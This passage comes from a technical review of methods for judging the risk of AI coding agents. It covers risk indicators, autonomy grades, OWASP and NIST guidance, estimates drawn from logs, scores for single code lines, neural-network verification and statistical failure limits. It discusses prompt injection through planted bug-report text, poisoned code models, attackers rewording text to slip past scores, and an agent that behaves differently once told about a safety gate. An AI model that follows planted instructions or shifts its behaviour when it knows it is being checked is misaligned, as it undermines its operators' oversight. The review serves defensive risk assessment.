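Schwerdtner and colleagues calculate this average separately for each situation and call the results key risk indicators. The overall risk is a weighted average of the indicators. For the bank's agent, with invented figures:

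| Situation | Share of tasks | Average loss per task | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 95% | $1 | $0.95 |
| Badly worded request | 4% | $3 | $0.12 |
| Request with planted instructions | 1% | $10,000 | $100.00 |

The total is about $101 per task. If only 0.1% of the tasks contained planted instructions, it would be about $11. Because the indicators are kept separate, the bank could recalculate this without running the model again. But the result depends almost entirely on the share of tasks with planted instructions, for which the bank has the least evidence.

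The framework's only trial involved 20 image classifiers and no code. Schwerdtner and colleagues altered small photographs with changes in brightness, artificial rain and fog, random noise and three kinds of attack. They counted every change of label as equally harmful and gave the indicators equal weight in the final score, so the trial did not use realistic damages or likelihoods. It did show why separate indicators are useful, because one change to the training made the classifiers much more robust to attacks but hardly affected their robustness to the other disturbances.

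### Grades for autonomy and impact

Several frameworks from 2026 avoid probabilities altogether. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, grade each use of a language model by how independently it works and how much harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy has four levels:

- 0, assisted: the model helps with material the user provides.
- 1, guided: it makes suggestions, and a person approves each one.
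- 2, supervised: it carries out tasks while a person watches and can step in.
- 3, fully automated: its output takes effect without a check.

Impact is rated low, medium or high. A matrix combines impact and autonomy level into a risk grade of minimal, low, medium or high, and each grade comes with recommended precautions. For example, a tool that suggests improvements to engineering requirements has autonomy level 1 and medium impact, so its risk is low.

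The bank's agent has autonomy level 3 and high impact, which puts it in the highest grade. It would need extensive testing, a fallback if it fails, and a way for people to intervene. If an engineer had to approve each merge, the agent would drop to level 1, even if the engineer read the changes carelessly.

Otten and colleagues relate their scheme to car safety standards, which assess severity, controllability and exposure. Impact corresponds to severity, and autonomy corresponds to controllability. They interpret exposure as how widely and how often an organisation uses the model, but the matrix doesn't include it. An agent that merges one change a month therefore gets the same grade as one that merges a thousand a day. The matrix also leaves out robustness, so the bank could switch to a model that is ten times easier to attack without changing the grade.

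*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses more detailed inputs. An assessor scores twelve properties of an agent from 1 to 3, including its autonomy, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions can be undone. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on other properties cannot offset it. The bank's agent scores 3 for autonomy, which is enough to put it in that tier.

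ARC also averages the twelve scores to distinguish low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average never affects that distinction. An agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, in which case the average is also 1. The highest score determines the tier, apart from separate rules for the agent's level of autonomy.

ARC's general checklist affects which controls it recommends but not the tier. For coding assistants, ARC replaces it with a checklist of 20 dangers, including prompt injection, poisoned training data and invented package names. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The manager of the business that uses the agent sets the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. The second signature is sensible because the manager may benefit from a low score.

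### Guidance from OWASP and NIST

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of the ten most serious security risks in various kinds of software. In December 2025, it released a list for AI agents, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). In August 2026, it released a new edition of its list for applications of language models, which it says draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that relatively few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. Excessive agency, which means giving an agent more power than it needs, ranked third.

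The bank can use these lists to decide where to look. Both entries apply to its agent, which reads planted text and has permission to merge. But the rankings cover all applications together, so they do not measure how much risk this agent carries.

OWASP also has a scoring system for agents, AIVSS, which does assess individual cases. It starts from CVSS, the usual severity score for software vulnerabilities, and adjusts it for ten factors that can make a vulnerability worse in an agent. For the bank, a flaw rated moderate in an ordinary program could score higher because the agent acts alone.

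The AIVSS manual warns about ordinal scales, and the warning applies to most frameworks of this kind. On an ordinal scale, a higher number means more of something, but the steps need not be equal. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. If a company multiplies severity by autonomy, an agent with a severity of 2 and an autonomy of 5 scores 10, the same as an agent with a severity of 10 and an autonomy of 1, but that is no reason to believe that the two are equally risky.

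NIST, the US standards institute, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. It plans a separate selection of controls, called an overlay, for each of five uses, including single agents and groups of agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, the agent overlays are still only proposals. (The title reflects an executive order of September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) Only the overlay for predictive AI has even a published outline. Once finished, an agent overlay could give the bank a list of safeguards to consider, but not an estimate of the remaining risk.

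### Estimating a change from the agent's logs

Suppose the bank wants to add a gate that refuses suspicious merges and lets the agent try again. Zhao and colleagues ask how much the bank can learn from its existing logs before it switches the gate on. For each logged task, software determines whether the gate would have refused a merge. If not, the logged outcome still applies, but if so, the log cannot show what the agent would have done next.

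Suppose the bank has logged 1,000 tasks. The gate would have changed nothing in 960 of them, nine of which ended in harm, and would have refused a merge in the other 40. If none of those 40 would have ended in harm after the refusal, the harm rate with the gate is 0.9%. If all of them would have, it is 4.9%. To narrow this range, the bank can rerun only those 40 tasks, starting from the agent's saved state just before each refusal.

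Zhao and colleagues tried this with agents in an isolated command-line environment. A log of 7,200 tasks was not enough to decide whether to accept either of two such gates. After they reran only the blocked tasks, their predictions of harm came within 1.5 percentage points of live results. They reached the same decisions with half the agent calls a live test would have needed.

The logs must also record when harm happened, because a gate that ends a task prevents only the harm that would have come later. Without the timing, the highest harm rate consistent with the logs was up to 2.5 times as high.

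The method assumes that nothing except the gate changes and that the agent does not behave differently because it expects the gate. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate, the predictions no longer matched the live runs. An attacker who learns of the gate could also write different text, and old logs would not show the effect.

### Whether the grades agree and predict

A framework can look reasonable and still fail in practice. Two competent assessors might grade the same agent differently, or the agents with high risk grades might have no more incidents than the others. To check whether assessors agree, researchers could give several teams the same descriptions and compare their grades. To check whether the grades predict incidents, they could grade many agents and count the incidents over the following year.

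Khlaaf, Schwerdtner, Otten and their respective colleagues report neither kind of test, and Otten and colleagues say that their scheme still needs validation. ARC's paper acknowledges that users may interpret its scores differently, and its own examples show how this can happen. It gives agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for their authority to act, although its scoring guide defines 1 as "read-only or advisory" and reserves 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. An assessor who followed the guide literally could move these agents from medium to high risk. The paper also says that autocomplete tools should fall in the low-risk tier, but it rates its sample tool as medium risk.

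OWASP's latest list comes somewhat closer to a test. In a September release (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which supports the project, says that it is the first edition to weigh the experts' ranking against a large body of incident data. The ranking and the data agreed most clearly on excessive agency. However, the comparison covers past incidents across the whole field, so it does not show that a high score for one agent predicts trouble. Zhao and colleagues did compare predictions with later results, but for two gates in a laboratory, not for incidents at companies.

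### Risk scores for single lines of code

A reviewer at the bank also needs to know which lines of a particular change deserve attention. *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States* (Huang, Nishikino and colleagues, 2025) presents PtTrust, a tool for this that uses the model's internal states, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. Earlier research suggested that these numbers follow recognisable patterns when a model makes a mistake.

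Code Llama, one of the models they tested, has 8,192 such numbers per token in each layer, far too many to learn from with a few hundred labelled examples. PtTrust therefore uses only an early layer, and only the token that ends each line. It then compresses these states with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe its input with a few active features and to rebuild the input from them. If s is the vector of internal states, the two steps are

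z = TopK(W₁(s − b₁) + b₂)

ŝ = W₂z + b₁

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so z is a short description of the line. Training minimises ‖s − ŝ‖², the squared distance between s and its reconstruction ŝ. A second term in the training objective pushes the descriptions of correct and faulty lines at least a set distance apart.

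This stage needs no human labels for model-generated code. Huang and colleagues used programming exercises and collections of known bugs, and created more faults by swapping or deleting lines. For the second stage, they had the model write or repair programs for 368 Python tasks and then marked the faulty lines. A small network learned from the marked programs to give each line a risk score between 0 and 1, so that the riskiest lines can be listed first.

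They tested PtTrust with Code Llama-34B, StarCoder2-15B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on three kinds of task: editing code (EditEval), translating between Python and Java (Code Lingua) and repairing Java programs (Defects4j). The main measure was the share of faulty tokens that fall within the highest-ranked lines. They also tested three other methods. The simplest ranks lines by how low a probability the model gave its own tokens, and it was often the strongest of the three. The table shows the share of faulty tokens in the single highest-ranked line, first for PtTrust and then for this simple method.

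| Model | Editing | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 34.9% / 25.6% | 22.3% / 4.0% | 28.7% / 26.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 30.2% / 23.9% | 21.6% / 3.4% | 20.7% / 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 28.7% / 25.7% | 17.7% / 3.1% | 19.3% / 25.4% |

PtTrust was much better than the simple method on translation, but worse on repair for Qwen2.5-Coder. One likely reason is that this model had made only 60 errors on the repair tasks used for training, which were all in Python, while the test tasks were in Java. The five highest-ranked lines contained between 43% and 80% of the faulty tokens, so a reviewer who read only those lines could miss many of the faulty tokens.

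The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o labelled the faulty lines for most of the data. The researchers checked 96 cases in which it had failed to repair the program and found the labels wrong in 19.

These results assume that the program is known to be faulty. Huang and colleagues also tested whether PtTrust could tell faulty programs from correct ones. It beat the other methods in seven of nine comparisons, but those methods performed poorly. On editing tasks, PtTrust was 62.7% accurate for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had solved 134 of the 194 tasks. If that accuracy covers all 194 tasks, calling every program correct would have been more accurate, at 69.1%.

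PtTrust's score can therefore rank lines, but it does not give the probability of a failure. It doesn't measure severity either. During training, longer faulty lines counted as more urgent than short ones, yet one wrong character in a payment limit could cost the bank more than a long broken log message.

The score may not reveal an attack, because PtTrust was trained on ordinary mistakes, such as lines in the wrong order and programs that fail their tests. A model that follows a planted instruction may write insecure code that does what the instruction specified, and its internal states need not resemble those of a model making a mistake. If the insecure program passes its tests, this kind of training would label its lines as correct. An attacker who could see the scores might also keep changing the planted text until the dangerous line ranked low.

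Huang and colleagues warn that such predictors can fail on code that differs from their training data, and this happened in the repair results even without an attacker. They suggest that other labels could extend the method to security. This is worth trying, but the test should include attacks designed to evade the score. Users of closed commercial models could not run PtTrust because they have no access to the models' internal states.

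### Attackers who adapt

Estimating the risk from attacks requires knowing how often they occur and how often they succeed. The main objection to such estimates is that neither frequency is fixed. How often rain falls on a car's camera doesn't depend on how well the software handles it, but an attacker who fails can change the method and try again. Schwerdtner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a city where there is a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign to mislead it. That figure would not stay at 0.1% if criminals found a way to profit from tampering.

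The success rate is just as unstable. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. Attackers also learn from failure, and the AIShellJack tests showed that success can depend heavily on the wording of the planted text. A measured rate of 1% therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and a better attacker may succeed far more often.

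Past incident counts can understate risk. SC Media (2026) links the high ranking of prompt injection, despite its few reported incidents, to the effort that goes into preventing it. If this effort keeps incidents rare, a company that relaxed its defences because of the low count would soon see more of them.

One reply is to assume that an attack happens instead of guessing how often. Researchers on image recognition do this with a measure called adversarial risk, which is the largest damage that any permitted perturbation of an input could cause, averaged over the inputs. The bank could use it to compare two models against an attacker with stated limits. But Schwerdtner and colleagues reject it as a general measure of risk because it gives a very unlikely disaster the same weight as a common one, and the bank would still not know how much to spend on protection.

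Another response is to limit the damage, which requires less knowledge of the attacker. Bargury recommends restricting in advance what a fooled agent can reach. In the bank's third arrangement, a successful attack costs the bank $20,000 however clever it is, as long as the attacker cannot get from the test server to the live system.

The bank can also calculate how many attempted attacks would justify a safeguard. Suppose that reviewing every merge costs $50,000 a year and catches 90% of successful attacks, each of which would cost $1 million. If 1% of attempts succeed, the review saves an average of $9,000 per attempt and pays for itself if there are at least six attempts a year. If the success rate rises to 20%, one attempt every three and a half years is enough. The bank does not know exactly how many attacks it faces or how often they would succeed, but it may be able to judge whether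 attempts are frequent enough to justify the review.

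## Proofs about the network itself

Unlike a measured success rate, a proof about the network holds for every input in the set it covers, including attacks no one has tried yet. Researchers have produced such proofs for image classifiers and small control systems. Code generators are much harder to verify, partly because of their size and partly because it is unclear what to prove.

### The verification problem

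A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. To verify it, a researcher chooses a set X of allowed inputs and a property ψ that every output should have, and tries to prove that

ψ(f(x)) is true for every x in X.

As Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. They prove the property by showing that no counterexample exists. The most widely studied property is local robustness. For an image classifier, X might contain every version of a cat photograph in which no pixel value has changed by more than 1/255 of the full range, and ψ might require the label to remain "cat".

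Many of the networks in this research consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)). Once the case for each neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Each network in ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, has only 300 neurons but up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

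In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early verifier, and proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They proved this by translating one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula.

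A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows how such a translation works. Each input of the network stands for one variable of the formula, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, and a second output detects inputs that lie between 0 and 1. A verifier that determines whether the network can ever produce the right pair of outputs therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

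A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property. A complete verifier also proves or disproves every property, given enough time, but in the worst case that time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many verifiers are therefore incomplete. They calculate a region that contains all possible outputs but may also contain points the network never produces. If every point in the region has the property, so does every real output. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the points that lack the property may not be real outputs.

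### Bounds from intervals and from lines

The simplest way to calculate such a region is interval propagation. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the lowest and highest value of each neuron, layer by layer. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b, the limits are

lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where l and u are the limits of x, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. This takes little more time than running the network, but it ignores any connection between the neurons of a layer.

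Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second adds them to get z. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so interval propagation bounds z between −4 and 4. But z could be 4 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Because x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and its true range is −2 to 2. Interval propagation therefore returns "unknown" for the property that z never exceeds 3, although the property is true.

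Linear bound propagation avoids this error by expressing the bounds as formulas in the original inputs. In the example, it adds the formulas for y₁ and y₂, gets 2x₁, and inserts the limits of x₁ only at the end. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN. A ReLU neuron is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

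λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. CROWN combines these lines backwards through the network until it has one linear formula below the output and one above it.

The choice of λ can decide whether a proof succeeds. For example, a tiny network that computes f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x for inputs between −1 and 1 outputs the absolute value of x, which is never below 0. The lower bound is −x with λ = 0 and x with λ = 1, and both can be as low as −1. With λ = ½, the bound is exactly 0. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

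Replacing part of CROWN's calculation with interval propagation, the simpler method, can make the bounds much looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did this when they split CROWN between two graphics cards, using interval propagation for some of the intermediate bounds to reduce communication. They tested it on networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 256 neurons per layer. With two layers, the results matched ordinary CROWN apart from rounding. With four layers, bounds differed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound, but one that is off by several hundred is unlikely to prove anything useful.

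### Splitting the problem

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones, a method called branch-and-bound. It picks a ReLU neuron and treats positive and negative inputs to it separately. The neuron is exactly linear in each half, so the bounds usually become tighter. If a half remains undecided, the verifier splits it at another neuron. In the tiny network above, f(x) equals x when x is positive and −x when it is negative. Both are at least 0, so one split is enough even with a badly chosen slope.

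With enough time, this procedure settles every case, but each split can double the number of cases. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates the bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics card, but it still needs a time limit.

VNN-COMP compares such tools every year on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting proved only 544 properties, though it also ran without a graphics card.

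The 94% covers only problems that came from people who work on verification and that participants voted to include in the main track, so it does not mean that tools can verify 94% of networks. Some of the problems were too easy to be informative, and others were deliberately set near the limit of current tools.

Image classifiers that Kaulen trained specifically to make their robustness provable give a better picture of that limit. One network correctly classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs in ten categories. For 66.0% of all the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. A wider version of the network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. The tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the photographs, up from 6.6% for the first network, with about 17 minutes allowed for each photograph.

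The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition had only 18 problems for it, and the easiest allowed only a single pixel to change. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of difficulty on its own. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights, but it had just one hidden layer. They also proved a robustness property of a much deeper image classifier without any splits.

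When they used branch-and-bound, storing the slopes for all the neurons and cases took far more memory than storing the weights, which they had expected to limit the size of the networks they could verify. For one digit classifier, the weights took about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Spreading the weights over more graphics cards, as developers do when they train large language models, would therefore barely help.

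A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They counted none for the second-placed tool, vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round every number, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

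### Why attention is hard to verify

Almost all current code generators are transformers, and their most important operation is attention. A transformer represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. For the token at position i, an attention head calculates a score for each token j that it can attend to:

sⱼ = zᵢᵀ M zⱼ.

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of the two tokens, and training determines the matrix M. The part of the formula that comes from zᵢ is the query, and the part from zⱼ is the key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of information from all the tokens.

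Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the difficulty in verifying attention comes from multiplying queries by keys to compute the scores, not from softmax. If each score can vary within fixed limits and everything else stays the same, sorting is enough to find the worst case exactly, even though softmax is a curved function that depends on all the scores together. The problem becomes hard when the query and a key both vary, because the effect of changing one then depends on the value of the other.

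If each number in the two vectors can vary within its own limits, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even for a single head and two tokens. Ataei also proves that once the score can vary by a moderate amount, no fast method can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

The exact worst case is easier to compute, and takes little time, if the query cannot change or if each token has a list of possible replacements, even when the query token is among those that can change. The second case resembles choosing between variable names.

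Suppose hⱼ measures how much token j contributes in the direction of interest. The head's output in that direction is then

(Σ exp(sⱼ) hⱼ) / (Σ exp(sⱼ)).

To find out whether it can exceed some value λ, one can multiply by the denominator and ask whether

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ)

can be greater than zero. For a given query, each term in this sum depends on only one token, so the method picks the best replacement for each token separately. It repeats this for different values of λ until it has found the highest value the output can reach, and then does the same for every possible query. With 20 tokens and ten candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs, but the method only needs about 2,000 scores.

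The result covers one head that takes the listed vectors directly as input. After the first layer of a transformer, every token's vector also depends on other tokens, so each position no longer has a short list of candidates. The method also lets every token change independently. If a variable name occurs five times, the method includes versions in which only three of the five change, and most of those programs would not run.

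### Bounds for GPT-2 and for small classifiers

When the vectors vary continuously, Ataei developed a bound that treats the scores and the information from each token together. CROWN bounds each operation separately and adds up the errors, even when the worst cases of two operations cannot occur at the same time, as in the example with x₁ and x₂.

Ataei compared the two on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with five short texts. The comparison used the fifth token of each text, so each head read five tokens. The table shows how much the bounds typically overestimated the worst case, as a share of the full range over which the head's output could move. The size of the change is relative to the length of each token's vector.

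| Query | Size of the change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The new bound was tighter on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. With a varying query and changes of 1%, CROWN's error was more than twice the output's range, so a user with only CROWN's result would have learned very little. They could not have known whether the head was fragile or the bound was loose.

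The new bound took about 10 seconds per head with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one, compared with one or two hundredths of a second for CROWN. When a head had 13 input tokens, the new bound typically took more than six minutes. Ataei describes a smaller version of the calculation that would grow more slowly with the length of the text, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

The changes in these tests were also very small. Renaming a variable would probably move a token's vector by much more than 1%. Bounds on individual heads also don't prove a bound for GPT-2 as a whole, because errors grow through later operations and layers. Ataei estimates that bounding operations one by one exaggerates the curved part of a single GPT-2 block's response by about a factor of 100. The new method has not yet been extended through several layers.

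Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, verified complete but small transformers. Their method, BuFFeT, improves the bound on the product of a query number q and a key number k. If both lie between −1 and 1, the product is at most q − k + 1 and also at most k − q + 1. When q is 1 and k is −1, the true product is −1, but the first formula gives 3 while the second gives exactly −1. When the signs are reversed, the two results swap.

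The earlier method that BuFFeT is compared against uses only one of these two formulas. BuFFeT mixes them and adjusts the mixture for each product, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. Any mixture is a valid bound, so the result remains sound.

The test covered ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative, with 140 problems for each. Eight were standard transformers with one to six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. BuFFeT searched for the largest change to one word's vector that provably could not alter the label. With one layer, its results were about the same as the earlier method's or slightly better. With six layers, the provable change was up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method's, because the improvements accumulated from layer to layer.

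### The size of code generators

None of the networks in these studies is a code generator. The most similar network in VNN-COMP is a malware classifier with at most 1.5 million parameters. The competition's image-classifying transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and an accuracy of around 60%. Their designers made them unusually small and simplified one of the standard operations so that verification tools could handle them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that Tran and colleagues poisoned, has about 420,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these transformers.

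Longer inputs make the problem harder because each additional token adds another score to bound in every attention head. Ataei's main calculations involved at most 13 tokens, while a coding agent may read thousands before it writes a line of code.

Some researchers are working on larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on ZonoGPT, whose title describes it as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But even an efficient method of this kind needs the model's parameters, so only the developer could apply it to a closed commercial model. Randomized smoothing, covered in the next section, needs only the model's answers, but its guarantee is statistical.

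### Inputs made of tokens

Local robustness suits code less well than images because variable names are discrete. A verifier can draw a box around the vectors of all the permitted names, but most points in the box do not correspond to any name. The verifier then has to prove the property for inputs that can never occur, and the proof may fail only because of them.

One VNN-COMP benchmark tries this approach on whole sentences. For each sentence, it uses a set of variations, including paraphrases by a language model, that another network has turned into vectors. The task is to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the smallest box around these vectors. The proof covers only this classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger network that produced the vectors. A paraphrase that is not in the set may also lie outside the box.

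A box, which allows each position in the input to change slightly, cannot express the rules of code. *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation* (2022) says that developing a verification method for transformers that process code is challenging, and that altered code must still follow the rules of syntax. A box also excludes programs with an unused line inserted, because the insertion shifts all later tokens to new positions.

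Early work on code models defined the permitted changes as edits to a program. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) considers an adversary that can apply k edits in a row, such as renaming a variable, and always finds the most harmful sequence. The definition is precise, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with k. If 100 edits are possible at each step, there are 10 billion sequences of five. The paper trains models to be more robust against this adversary.

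Bielik and Vechev's *Adversarial Robustness for Models of Code* (2020) also concerns training. The models predict variable types and are trained to decline uncertain cases and to rely on fewer parts of the program. A model that ignores most of a program gives an attacker fewer places to interfere, though this alone does not prove that an attack will fail.

### Long outputs chosen by chance

A classifier runs the network once per answer, whereas a code generator runs it once per token. Even if a verifier could prove that the first token stays the same for every permitted prompt, it would still have to prove this for each later token in the program. If one token can change, the verifier has to follow both versions from there. Some of these changes will be harmless, so requiring a proof that the text never changes would be too strict.

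When the model samples its tokens, we can ask how likely it is to produce a bad program. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, calculate such probabilities with a tool called LLMChecker, which builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold or it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It combines the rest into a single branch that it does not explore. A standard program for analysing random processes then calculates the probability that the text has a certain property.

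The tests checked properties of ordinary text, such as whether it mentioned men more than women or copied a novel. In one test, the researchers gave two of Google's Gemma models the opening words of *Lolita* and looked at the next five tokens. The probability of closely reproducing the original was at least 33% for the seven-billion-parameter model and 6% for the two-billion-parameter one.

These models are far larger than the networks in VNN-COMP. LLMChecker can handle them because it only runs the model and records the probabilities, without analysing its internal calculations. The drawback is that each result holds for just one prompt. To study the effect of changing a word, Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in one prompt with synonyms such as "athlete" and analysed each version separately. The probability of male-leaning text varied considerably between versions.

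The unexplored branch can also hold much of the probability. One test used a threshold of 80% at each of five steps. If the tool had kept exactly 80% every time, the explored texts would have had a total probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For Mistral-7B, the calculated probability of text that leaned towards men was 3.65%, but unexplored texts could add to this. A readability test over ten tokens used a threshold of 60%, for which the same calculation gives only 0.6%.

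The Mistral test covered only five tokens, but it took more than 13 hours and produced a tree with about 255,000 states. Even a short function may need 100 tokens. If three tokens were likely at every step, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible functions of that length. One could replace the measure of readability with a tool that looks for vulnerabilities, but after ten tokens there would seldom be enough of a program to analyse.

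### No formula for a secure program

All these methods need an exact property ψ. For a classifier, ψ is the simple numerical condition that the right label scores higher than the others. For a code generator, a security property is harder to state because security depends on what the finished program does and where people use it. A function that deletes any file the user names may be fine in a personal script but disastrous on a public web server, and the prompt may not specify which one the programmer is writing.

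In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, described earlier, a completion model had to choose between the encryption modes ECB and CBC. A researcher could try to prove a narrower property, that the score for "CBC" stays above the score for "ECB" at that point, whatever the variables are named. This has the same form as a property of a classifier. Ataei's method can already bound part of it, how much a single attention head directly adds to the difference between two tokens' scores.

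But this property is much weaker than security. The model could choose CBC and still hard-code the secret key, or call another function that uses ECB. A proof that the answer never changes with the variable names would be even weaker, because a poisoned model that always outputs ECB would pass.

Prompt injection raises a different problem, which is how to choose the set X. An attacker who files a bug report can write anything, so X would have to include every possible report. The property would have to let the report guide the repair but not influence the output in any other way, and nobody has a formula for that either.

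Checking the finished program instead avoids the difficulties of size and sampling, but somebody still has to state what that program must do.

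## Guarantees obtained by sampling

Most of the proofs in the last section analyse the inside of a network, which limits them to small models. A tester can instead run a code generator of any size many times, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

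### From a test result to a limit

Suppose a tester gives a code generator 300 randomly chosen requests, and all 300 programs work. The failure rate is probably not zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If 2% of programs failed, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. If 1% failed, the chance would be 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

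A method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 extends this reasoning to any number of failures. If x of n programs fail, the upper limit u is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

With no failures, this reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99% for 300 programs. With three failures in 300, u is about 2.6%. A tester who also wants a lower limit usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which raises the upper limit after 300 successes to 1.2%.

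If n test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that fewer than one program in 1,000 fails therefore takes about 3,000 successes in a row, and showing that fewer than one in a million fails takes about three million. At ten cents per run, three million runs would cost $300,000.

The 95% applies to the method, which gives a wrong limit in at most one test in 20. A company that tests 20 models and advertises only the best result may well be advertising a wrong limit.

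### The fixed distribution

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and all the inputs come from one fixed distribution. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, the trials are not independent unless the tester clears the notes. The model must also stay the same, so the limit may no longer hold if the provider updates the model.

An attacker does not draw inputs from the tester's distribution. If the 300 requests came with ordinary bug reports from a project's archive, the 1% limit does not cover a report written to mislead the agent. The tester could sample from a collection of known attacks instead, but the limit would then cover only attacks drawn from that collection.

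The limit also covers only the failures that the tester's checks detect. If the checks catch 21.4% of vulnerable programs, as the analysis tool Bandit did in Munir and colleagues' tests, nearly 5% of all programs could be vulnerable even with a limit of 1% on flagged programs.

### Certifying a distribution of prompts

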